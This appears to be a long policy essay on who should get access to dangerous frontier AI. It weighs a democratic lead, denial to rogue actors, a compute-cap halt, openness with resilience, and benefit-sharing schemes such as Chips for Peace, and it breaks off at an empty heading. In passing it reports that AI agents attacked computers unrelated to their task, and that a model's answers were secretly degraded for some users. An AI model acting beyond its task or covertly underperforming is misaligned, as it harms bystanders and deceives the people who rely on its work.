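### What the arithmetic assumes

The simplest argument for keeping the most dangerous AI in few hands is that more holders make a disaster more likely. If each holder has an independent chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster among *n* holders is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 per cent, that chance is about 3 per cent with three holders and 26 per cent with thirty. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured *p*.

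The result depends mainly on the assumption that *p* stays the same when the number of holders changes. If rivalry among three holders raised the chance to 10 per cent each, their combined chance would be 27 per cent, slightly worse than thirty holders at 1 per cent. The two arrangements would be equally dangerous if each of the three had a chance of about 9.6 per cent. Concentration could also make each holder safer, if it brought closer inspection or a less hurried race. Whether fewer holders would be safer therefore depends largely on how a small group of them would behave.

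The result also depends on the assumption that the holders fail independently. If all thirty holders used the same flawed safety method, they might all fail together or not at all. The chance of a disaster would then be 1 per cent, however many holders there were.

Even with few holders, the risk adds up over time. If each holder's annual risk *p* is 1 per cent, three holders have a 26 per cent chance of at least one disaster over ten years, the same as thirty holders in a single year. Keeping AI in few hands mostly provides more time, so it is most useful if somebody uses that time to lower *p*. Amodei similarly thinks that slowing development by even a year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend.

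In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and rejects the comparison to a roll of the dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster". This is a fair objection to the arithmetic, but it also weakens the simplest case for keeping the most dangerous AI in few hands, because if conduct matters so much, a careful thirtieth developer may add less danger than a careless third one.

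### A lead for democracies

Critics often conflate three policies that draw on these arguments: giving a bloc of democracies a lead, denying dangerous capabilities to terrorists and rogue actors, and imposing a halt on everyone.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing group of countries in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. He hoped that even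 the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the bargain than to compete.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* would keep the restrictions on China. It asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres outside China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. It also calls for measures against unauthorised distillation and for democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Anthropic had already urged tighter export controls in July, arguing that Chinese companies were using distillation to close the gap, as Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

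What has changed is the speed. The 2024 plan was to scale up quickly, but Amodei now wants to slow the improvement of AI models. He gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. The slowdown would have three steps:

1. Frontier companies admit permanent outside evaluators.
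2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The New Indian Express describes four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. None of the three steps concerns the benefits that the 2024 plan offered other countries.

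The November sequel adds proposals for American law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that they include independent tests, government authority to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei also says Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He still opposes a full stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

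So the leaders would now accept limits too, but lighter ones than they want for China. The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States can do both if chip controls slow China more than the new rules slow America, but then China has little reason to trust the offer of cooperation. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered the September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

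A more recent model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, describes a race between a leader and a laggard, according to The New Indian Express. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The newspaper says Amodei's essay assumes this situation and tries to deal with it by restricting chips. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, and a chip shortage does not make it stop. That is a reason to share evidence of danger with China, which the essay covers in one sentence, compared with three paragraphs on chips.

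The entente also needs other countries to take sides. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul doubts developing countries that rely on Chinese goods and investment will split into two economic blocs. He expects American lectures about communism to fail, especially if the United States offers no alternative to cheap Chinese AI models.

### Denial to terrorists and rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a second policy, which aims to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would use them for mass violence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, a company that prepares training data for AI developers.

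Under Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's non-proliferation plan, governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, much as they do with fissile material. Companies would protect model weights from theft, build safeguards into their models and check who their customers are. The three argue that rival powers share an interest in these measures, because a terrorist's engineered virus would threaten Beijing as much as Washington.

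"Superintelligence Strategy" takes a quite different view of a lasting national lead from the entente's. It argues that states will deter one another through what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by striking its data centres, so the attempt would be dangerous for that state. But the paper also recommends that the United States stay competitive, for example by making more chips at home, so the strategy as a whole is not neutral between countries.

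*America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress*, a 2026 opinion column in the American outlet The Blaze, distinguishes the aim of denying adversaries dangerous capabilities from that of keeping the world's AI industry centred on the United States. It proposes stricter rules for transferring model weights than for ordinary use of a monitored online service, because the weights give the recipient a lasting capability. Yet it defines adversaries largely as particular countries, and calls for privileged access for allies that meet security standards.

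This policy is weakest in how it defines a rogue actor. Few people would defend a terrorist group's right to a model that helps design a virus, but a government that lists rogue states can also add a country over a trade or territorial dispute. Everyone who lives there then loses access to the model, whatever they intended to use it for.

### A halt that binds the leaders

In November 2025 the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and all members would be barred from developing superintelligence until they could do so safely.

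The draft's main rule would bar anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be monitored. By outside estimates, the 2023 model GPT-4 took about twenty times as many operations as the cap allows, so American and Chinese companies would have to give up the kind of training that put them ahead. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to place it in a monitored facility. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Members could act against a state that tried to build superintelligence, even if that state had never joined the agreement.

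Milder proposals would also apply a limit at home. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a certain capability level is developed, either in the United States alone or internationally. It follows an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further and proposed a US law banning superintelligent AI.

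A halt is the only one of the three policies that would require the leaders to give up as much as everyone else. However, the MIRI draft would allow continued use of existing AI, so companies could apparently keep models they had trained before the cap. In that case, a South African developer could never train a model the size of GPT-4, while OpenAI would still have one. In this respect the cap resembles the nuclear treaty's cut-off date. Amodei objects that a halt is both infeasible and undesirable, and the MIRI team acknowledges that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

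### Where the charge of apartheid fits

The table puts the four questions from the history of nuclear and missile controls to each policy.

| Question | Lead for democracies | Denial to rogue actors | MIRI's halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exclude by status or conduct? | Mostly status: alliance and form of government | Conduct, until governments list whole countries | Conduct: the size of a training run |
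| Is there a route to admission? | Yes, by supporting the coalition, but on terms its leaders set | Yes for lawful users who meet security standards | States can join, but nobody may exceed the cap |
| Are those who exclude bound too? | Hardly in 2024, partly in 2026 | They must guard their models but may keep them | Yes, though they keep an advantage from the past |
| Do the excluded get something in return? | A share of the benefits if they support the coalition | Less danger of attack, and ordinary uses of AI | Less danger, and continued use of existing AI |

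The charge of apartheid applies most strongly to the democratic lead, because that policy aims to give democracies an advantage over other countries. If Chinese laboratories became the safest in the world, MIRI's halt would apply to them as before, and a policy of denying dangerous AI to rogue actors would give no grounds for singling them out. But the entente would still withhold chips from them, because it is meant to keep China behind.

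One could argue that a government's treatment of its people is conduct that China's rulers could change, but a Chinese hospital or university that loses access has no power to change it. The entente also answers two of the questions better than the missile regime did, because it offers countries a way to join and something in return. But membership and its benefits both depend on political support for the coalition, so a country could meet every safety standard and still stay outside because it wanted good relations with Beijing.

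The other two policies can also be unfair, but their designers could largely correct this. Governments could publish the evidence for calling an actor rogue and let the actor appeal. A treaty could require companies to share or delete their older models. But a similar change to the entente, such as offering the same chips to every country that met the same safeguards, would remove its central aim.

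### If China led instead

Defenders of the entente reply that somebody will lead in AI, and that the likely alternative is worse. In a January 2026 essay, summarised in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei calls China the country most likely to overtake the United States. He describes its government as an autocracy that runs a high-tech surveillance state, and writes that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, lists some of his fears: swarms of armed drones that choose their own targets, and a worldwide dictatorship able to see everything anyone does.

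The argument for preferring an American lead in AI to a Chinese one has some force. Elections, courts and newspapers may limit what a democratic government does with AI, and China's Communist Party faces no comparable check at home. Even a lead of a few years might be enough for an authoritarian government to make its power permanent. On this view, an American lead could be unfair to China and still be less dangerous for everyone else.

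In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and what China would do if it saw the United States gaining an overwhelming advantage. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances still matter. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh them, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

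Others distrust the people who would lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he does not want Amodei to set the pace. He notes that Anthropic is winning this race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei himself calls AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, since they control large data centres and can influence millions of users. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Anthropic on AI safety grounds, arguing that its own race towards superintelligence leads other companies to race too. Talk of a race may also lead governments to race. *ai race*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that describing AI as a winner-takes-all contest can make cooperation harder.

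The critics' best answer is perhaps that fear of authoritarian rule is a reason to keep the most powerful AI from the Chinese government, but not from India, Brazil or South Africa, which are democracies. To justify restricting them too, a defender needs another argument, for example that chips sold to Brazil would end up serving Chinese companies. That danger would justify strict rules against resale and remote use, but Brazil should be able to buy the chips if it follows those rules.

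## Two other answers: wide access with defences, and access in exchange for safeguards

The numerical argument for keeping dangerous AI in few hands assumes that governments can control how many actors have it. Advocates of openness expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever governments do, so they would put the effort into defences. Advocates of benefit sharing accept that some limits are necessary but want the countries that impose them to offer something in return, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons.

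### A falling price

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, answered Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's non-proliferation plan in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts their account of the danger and rejects only their conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading.

Toner's objection is that although training the best model in the world costs more every year, matching a given level of performance gets much cheaper once somebody has reached it. If a dangerous ability cost $100 million to reproduce at first, and the cost fell by two thirds each year, it would cost about $3.7 million after three years and about $137,000 after six. These figures are only illustrative, but she observes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.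 A government that worries about the most powerful models can watch a few huge clusters, but one that worries about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, has to watch more people every year.

Toner compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would first watch large stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

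Toner therefore proposes using the time before an ability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for it. Governments could help operators of power grids and water systems improve their security, and plan how to recover from a large cyberattack. They could also prepare for biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, watching for outbreaks and paying for vaccines that work against many viruses. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

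This works only if the defences are ready before the buffer ends. If a defence takes five years to build and the buffer lasts two, people are exposed for three years. Delaying the release of open models by a year, or forecasting the danger a year earlier, would cut that to two years. Toner supports both measures. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens. If she was right, more than a year of it has passed.

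Toner calls chip controls useless for stopping somebody with eight chips in a basement, but fairly realistic for limiting how many players can build the clusters that train frontier models. Her argument therefore undermines the use of terrorism to justify chip controls, but not the case for using them to slow a rival country, which is the purpose critics of technological apartheid object to most. She also excludes loss of control from her argument, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

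### Resilience instead of denial

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls hinder useful applications as well as harmful ones. They recommended complementing these controls with adaptation, meaning measures that reduce the harm from an AI capability that has already spread.

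The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more hostile to restriction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that governments should prepare for shocks they cannot predict. They call this resilience and divide it into four kinds of policy:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press;
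- building the knowledge that later defences will need, through research funding, rules on transparency and technical staff in government;
- setting up early warning systems, protecting whistleblowers and encouraging defenders to use AI;
- promoting competition, including through open models, and spreading authority among several regulators.

They think nearly everyone should be able to support the first three. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

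Narayanan and Kapoor reject non-proliferation partly because they doubt anyone can enforce it. Many organisations have published their code, data and training methods, and a state can easily afford a frontier model. They also think that successful enforcement would create new dangers. If thousands of applications ran on the same few models, an attacker who found one flaw could exploit it everywhere, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that safety work needs. A government that had relied on secrecy would have few other defences if someone stole the weights.

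They object partly on principle, arguing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their main example is a Californian safety bill, but the principle seems to apply more strongly across borders, since a programmer in Jakarta cannot vote against the American officials who restrict her.

In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that a restriction needs an unusually strong justification if it anticipates a harm nobody has demonstrated, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The American order of June 2026 on two Anthropic models comes close to meeting all three conditions. According to *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026), the order applied to foreigners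 in general, and the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not set up the necessary checks in time and withdrew both models worldwide.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. Anyone can download programs that automatically search software for flaws, and these programs have long worked on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained most from them in the end, partly because they know their own systems better than intruders do. In the early years of the internet, though, teenagers brought down some of the largest shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect trouble again for schools, hospitals and power grids.

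They also argue that governments prefer restrictions because the executive branch can restrict a company with a single order, whereas resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They are describing the United States, and a country with no AI safety institute and few security engineers would find resilience harder still. This alternative to exclusion therefore places the greatest demands on the states with the least capacity.

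Much also depends on how fast AI progresses. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. If AI progresses much faster than they expect, several dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for the first. Toner concedes that adaptation might fail in that case.

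### Open platforms and the people who control them

Andrew Ng, who used to lead the Google Brain research team, made a commercial case for openness in June 2026. He was responding to the order on Anthropic's models and to Anthropic's own rules. Ng accepted the limits that stopped customers from using its Fable 5 model for hacking or biological weapons, but he objected to the company restricting the model's use for developing competing language models. At first Anthropic secretly weakened the model's answers when it detected such work. After complaints, it agreed to tell users but kept the restriction.

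Ng compared this to Microsoft forbidding people to write rival software with its tools. He found it especially unfair because the industry, including Anthropic, had grown out of research that his former team at Google published freely. He concluded that businesses and governments would invest more in open-source AI because nobody could take it away from them, though he acknowledged that training frontier models is difficult.

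Ng argues persuasively about reliability but says less about danger. He thought Anthropic had built nothing resembling a bomb, so he did not need to explain what should happen if a company did. He also teaches and invests in AI, and people who build on other companies' models benefit when those models are cheap and open. Still, the rule against building competitors is hard to defend as protection against terrorists. Anthropic justified it by the danger of letting others make advances in AI, and that reasoning would justify keeping every follower behind.

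Open models may not give African countries much independence either. A Brookings essay considers open models as a way for African researchers to take part in AI safety. It counts any form of sharing as "open access", including online use of a closed model, and finds that developers still decide what to share and with whom. OpenAI initially committed to transparency but later retreated from it, and the French company Mistral has moved in the same direction. Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher, said he met scepticism when he asked for access to models.

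Even a free model needs hardware to run on. In a survey of data scientists on the African platform Zindi, 1 per cent had specialised AI chips on site and 4 per cent paid to use them through the cloud. The other 95 per cent relied on ordinary laptops or on free online tools with tight limits. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America.

The Brookings essay suggests that researchers pool their computing power and specialise in something the developers lack, such as testing models in African languages. They could then offer their results in return for access. The essay also calls on developers' countries to commit to sharing AI's benefits. Openness removes a legal barrier, so it helps most in countries like India that already have engineers and data centres. Elsewhere, it would need funding too.

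### When the attacker keeps the advantage

The main objection to wide access is that defences may not catch up, particularly in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but someone has to design, test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works. The first Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year, which was extraordinarily fast, but millions of people had already died by then.

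Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information about biological weapons is already online, and that restricting dangerous materials and equipment works whether an attacker learned from a model or a website. They add that an attack requires several practical steps at which someone could stop it. But a website cannot look at a failed experiment and explain what went wrong. Cullen O'Keefe worries in *Chips for Peace* (2024) that future models might help attackers solve problems as they arise, making up for the tacit knowledge, or practical laboratory skill, that attackers often lack. He noted that the models of the time were not very useful for such work.

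Screening DNA orders is a good defence, but it also restricts access, at a later stage. Suppliers have to decide which customers to trust, and a little-known laboratory in Kinshasa may find it harder to show that it is trustworthy than one in Boston. In principle suppliers judge customers by their conduct, but in practice screening can exclude people by nationality unless somebody helps honest laboratories to qualify.

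The defences would also be unequal. At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten Africans was fully vaccinated. If engineered pathogens became easier to make, Malawi would face the same danger as Germany but have much less protection. Wide access to AI without wide access to vaccines could therefore leave the people now excluded from AI worse off. This is the strongest reason for caution about openness, and it comes from the same inequality that critics of restriction complain about.

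Wide access can still exclude some uses. A provider could refuse help with pathogens while offering translation and programming to every country. This is harder with open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. The case for delaying access is therefore strongest for the weights of models that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and weak for most other uses. Toner's position allows such a delay. The remaining dispute is about how long it should last and who may use the model in the meantime.

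That last question matters because an adaptation buffer protects mainly those who can use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave a few dozen American enterprises access to find and repair flaws in their own software. *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, 2026) says the White House reportedly blocked wider access. An Indian bank gains when Microsoft repairs Windows, but it could not use Mythos to test the software it had written itself.

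### What rich countries could share

Benefit sharing starts from that kind of complaint. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, defines it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's benefits. The report describes three things that countries or companies could share. The table adds who would probably benefit first and what could go wrong.

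| What is shared | Who benefits first | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, data, training and know-how | AI developers in the receiving country | They might build dangerous systems or join a race |
| Use of finished AI systems | People and companies with electricity and internet access | The provider could cut off online access, and nobody can recall open weights |
| Part of the profits or tax revenue from AI | Potentially the poorest people | The country gains income but no ability to build AI |

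Governments could set up a common pool of computing power, as European states did with particle physics equipment at CERN, or pay for developers to use someone else's cloud. Donors could support universities and research jobs in recipient countries as well as training, because trained researchers may otherwise move abroad. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. A share of the income from AI could reach people as cash, as equity in AI companies or through a global fund.

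Dennis and colleagues give five reasons for doubt. Markets might spread the benefits anyway, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries by January 2025. The leading states might refuse to take part. Sharing could put dangerous systems in more hands. Rivalry between states could limit what they offer, and a powerful state could use the benefits to coerce the countries that receive them.

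Sharing AI technology can also make a race worse. It narrows the gap, so a country that had no hope of catching up may decide that it now has a chance. Sharing money or finished applications carries less of this risk than sharing the means of building a frontier model, but it is also less useful to a country that wants independence.

Another danger, Dennis and colleagues warn, is that a country that had planned around shared benefits could end up more vulnerable if the supplier broke its promise. They propose starting with low-risk measures, such as better digital infrastructure and AI applications for development, and negotiating the rest in a forum that includes the countries meant to benefit.

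### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, offers the most complete bargain. The name refers to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. Members of Chips for Peace would make three commitments:

1. They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes.
2. They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with members in the Global South.
3. They would keep high-risk AI from countries outside the agreement, for example through controls on chips, cloud computing and model weights.

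The three are meant to support one another. Shared benefits would compensate members for accepting the rules, and the controls would stop outsiders from gaining an advantage by ignoring them. A central organisation would publish standards, and each government would enforce them on its own companies. The organisation's experts would inspect, members would review one another, and the most powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A member that broke the rules could be expelled, which would cut it off from frontier chips and software.

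Unlike Amodei's "entente", Chips for Peace would admit most states that accept its three commitments. O'Keefe leaves open whether members must be democracies, and recognises that the scheme would be much weaker if China developed its own chips and stayed outside. He also wants receiving countries to help design the benefits from the start and to choose among options such as cheap access, computing time and cash.

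The hardest problem is that a member could take the benefits and leave, keeping any chips or model weights it has received. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that empower a country but that it would lose if it defected. It is not clear that such benefits exist. Cloud access ends with membership, but it leaves the member dependent. Training engineers makes a country less dependent, but the training cannot be taken back. A government will probably feel that it has gained something lasting only if some of the benefits are, like training, ones it can keep.

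The scheme also relies on the United States and its allies to police themselves. O'Keefe admits that governments may be lenient towards their own leading companies, and that they will find it harder to regulate AI they build for themselves. He suggests procedures to restrain "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". These would have to be strong, because expelling the United States, unlike expelling Kenya, would deprive the other members of most of what they had joined to get.

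### Access as foreign policy

In practice, governments may have to offer political support in exchange for access. Lu and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Other AI Race*, advise the United States to promote its AI in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Washington would help American companies to build data centres there and adapt their products to local needs in health care or education. In return, these governments would follow American export controls, meet security standards for data centres and remove Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems.

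Of the three conditions, only the security standards are clearly a safeguard against dangerous AI. The other two serve the rivalry with China, though a leak through Chinese equipment could also matter for safety. Lu and Winter-Levy are open about the advantages for Washington. Washington can limit cloud computing whenever it needs to, and a country that has built its systems on one supplier's cloud cannot easily leave.

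Competition gives the receiving countries some bargaining power. In Southeast Asia, Chinese cloud companies typically charge 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones, and China's state banks usually lend without explicit political conditions. A country the size of Indonesia can use one side's offer to get better terms from the other. Small states have less to bargain with, and the proposal would deliberately focus on a few large markets.

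In May 2026 Rudra Chaudhuri, of India's Observer Research Foundation, proposed a separate arrangement for his country, which he called a "trusted AI corridor". The Indian and American governments would agree on rules under which companies could share their most capable models with Indian users. America's treaty allies already have procedures for receiving controlled technology. India is not a treaty ally, and its past deals on jet engines and drones needed pressure from the White House.

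India would have to promise safeguards, above all against distillation by countries such as China. In exchange, American companies would keep a market where Microsoft and Google had invested more than $30 billion in eight months. Chaudhuri points out that India could make this market harder to enter if it could not use the best models. This gives both sides a way to punish a broken promise, which most benefit-sharing schemes lack. But the order on Anthropic's models came less than a month later and made no exception for large customers. A corridor would need to bind the American government as well as the companies to prevent this from happening again.

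A corridor would also do little to change who is excluded and why. Any country could in principle give the same assurances, but few have a large enough market to persuade Washington to negotiate. If India were admitted because it is friendly with the United States and distrusts China, the group of trusted countries would only gain one more member.

### Sharing compute without the superpowers

In a working paper published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel in September 2026, Alicia García-Herrero and Soumitra Dutta propose instead to reduce the damage a supplier can do. They describe an "N-2 problem" in which only two of the world's N states, the United States and China, could build everything AI requires, and all the others depend on one or both.

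They propose that other states pool enough computing power to keep essential services running after a cutoff and to move important work elsewhere. They do not expect such a coalition to match American models. Its members would still depend on foreign technology, but the dependence would be "reversible rather than absolute", so a country that lost access could negotiate to regain it while its hospitals and tax offices kept running.

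The plan relies on countries having different strengths. García-Herrero and Dutta score seven economies on eleven layers of AI production and seven ways of governing technology. The European Union and India score well on governance but poorly on production. Taiwan makes the best chips but has little power to set rules. A coalition could combine these strengths. The European Union's shared supercomputers (EuroHPC) show that states can own machines jointly.

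The machines would probably still contain American-designed chips. Washington could refuse to sell replacements, and O'Keefe mentions possible built-in controls that would prevent certain uses of exported chips. A coalition would therefore have to buy its chips before a dispute and accept that they would age. It would also need models to run on them. Despite these limits, the plan protects against broken promises better than online access does, since nobody can easily take back a computer that is already in Finland or Bengaluru.

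The coalition does less for poor countries. None of the seven economies is in Africa or Latin America, and a state with few data centres has no obvious place in a coalition built on each member's contribution, unless the others admit that state out of solidarity. The coalition is also not mainly a safety agreement, though members could use the shared machines to test models.

### A UN fund and China's organisation

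Two offers are open to almost any developing country. The UN fund that António Guterres proposed in New Delhi has a target of $3 billion. According to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026), he said this was less than 1 per cent of the annual revenue of a single technology company. The article mentions no pledges.

Three billion dollars is a small sum for building frontier AI, enough for at most three of the largest training runs at the prices forecast for 2027. It would buy much more if spent on training people, local-language data and time on existing machines. Countries would apparently not have to accept safeguards to receive the money, which makes joining easy. But it also gives the countries that lead in AI little reason to contribute beyond generosity and the hope of new customers. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, and his successor will have to decide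 how hard to press for the money.

China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has advanced further. Premier Li Qiang proposed it on 26 July 2025, according to the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. Little more than a year later, it had its 38 members. Xi's offers of training places and joint AI centres cost Beijing little and don't require members to give up anything, but they also don't guarantee access to China's best models or chips. Membership would have a serious drawback only if Washington carried out its reported plan to make countries choose between the two camps.

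The table compares the five schemes.

| Scheme | Who could withdraw? | Who verifies? | Would the excluded gain enough to sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Any member, though an American exit would do most damage | Central inspectors, other members and intelligence services | Perhaps, if the benefits last and receiving countries help choose them |
| UN fund | Donors, by not paying | No safeguards to verify so far; auditors could check spending | Yes, because they give up nothing, but the sums are small |
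| India–US corridor | Either government, or a company | Terms still to be negotiated | India probably would; other countries gain nothing directly |
| Pooled compute | Any member, but the others keep their machines | The members themselves | Middle-sized economies might; poor countries need a subsidy |
| China's organisation | China could stop its aid, and members could leave | The aid on offer does not depend on inspections | Many already have, but Washington may raise the cost |

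Only Chips for Peace combines binding safeguards for the leading countries with benefits for the rest. It would also require the most from the US government, which may be why it is still a proposal.

### Why the ozone bargain worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a technology bargain that succeeded. It requires members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply but no reliable funding. India and China, where hundreds of millions of people still hoped to buy a refrigerator, stayed out.

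In 1990 the members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, with a planned $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if additional countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member state now belongs. The fund has since approved projects worth several billion dollars, and the world has phased out nearly all the chemicals originally covered.

The fund covered a clearly defined expense, the extra cost of compliance, such as what a refrigerator factory in Pune spent on converting its equipment. Donors therefore knew roughly what they were paying for, and a developing country did not have to pay for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. An executive committee with seven members from donor countries and seven from recipient countries approves the spending. If it has to vote, a decision needs a majority of each group, so neither can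 impose its wishes on the other.

The rich countries also gave up the chemicals first and accepted the same eventual ban. Substitutes were becoming available, some from the companies that had made CFCs, so people could keep their refrigerators. Staying out was costly because members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members. Cheating was also hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

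AI lacks several of these advantages. A country that gives up frontier AI has no equivalent substitute, and nobody can calculate what it has lost. No instrument on a mountaintop can detect a secret training run. The leaders in AI have not yet accepted a limit that others could share, and they disagree about how serious the danger is. Trade restrictions already exist, but they work mainly as a punishment because many excluded countries have no agreement they could sign to end them.

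Paying for compliance could still work for AI. Securing a data centre against theft, screening DNA orders and testing a model in Hausa all cost money, and these costs are much easier to calculate than the value of a frontier model. A fund with an evenly divided board could pay them. The money would matter more to a country such as Kenya if meeting the standard also gave it a right to buy the chips.

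## Do the controls follow danger or alliance?

Both sides of the dispute cite the United States' refusal to sell China its best AI chips. Critics see a country holding down a rival, while defenders see it keeping a dangerous technology from a hostile army. The refusal alone cannot settle the dispute, because a government that cared only about danger might make the same choice as one that cared only about its lead. Cases where the two would choose differently are more useful evidence.

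### What each motive would produce

A government that cared only about danger would identify a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, and restrict any model that offered more of it than people could already get elsewhere. The restriction would also apply to its own citizens, since an American can attack a power grid as easily as a foreigner can. Foreigners who met the same security conditions would get the same access. Any competent laboratory could test the model, and the restriction would end when somebody fixed the problem.

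A government that cared only about strategic advantage would base its controls on which countries are its rivals. It would withhold whatever helped them most, even for harmless purposes such as drug development, and would not relent if they improved their safeguards. It would have little reason to restrict its own companies. But it might sell freely to everyone else, since customers who build on American technology come to depend on it. Lifting a restriction therefore doesn't prove that a government has stopped pursuing advantage.

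No government bases its controls only on danger or only on alliance. Officials also act in haste, use whatever law is available, and quarrel with particular companies. The clearest evidence of which matters more is how a rule treats a careful rival, a careless ally and the government's own citizens.

### What officials say they want

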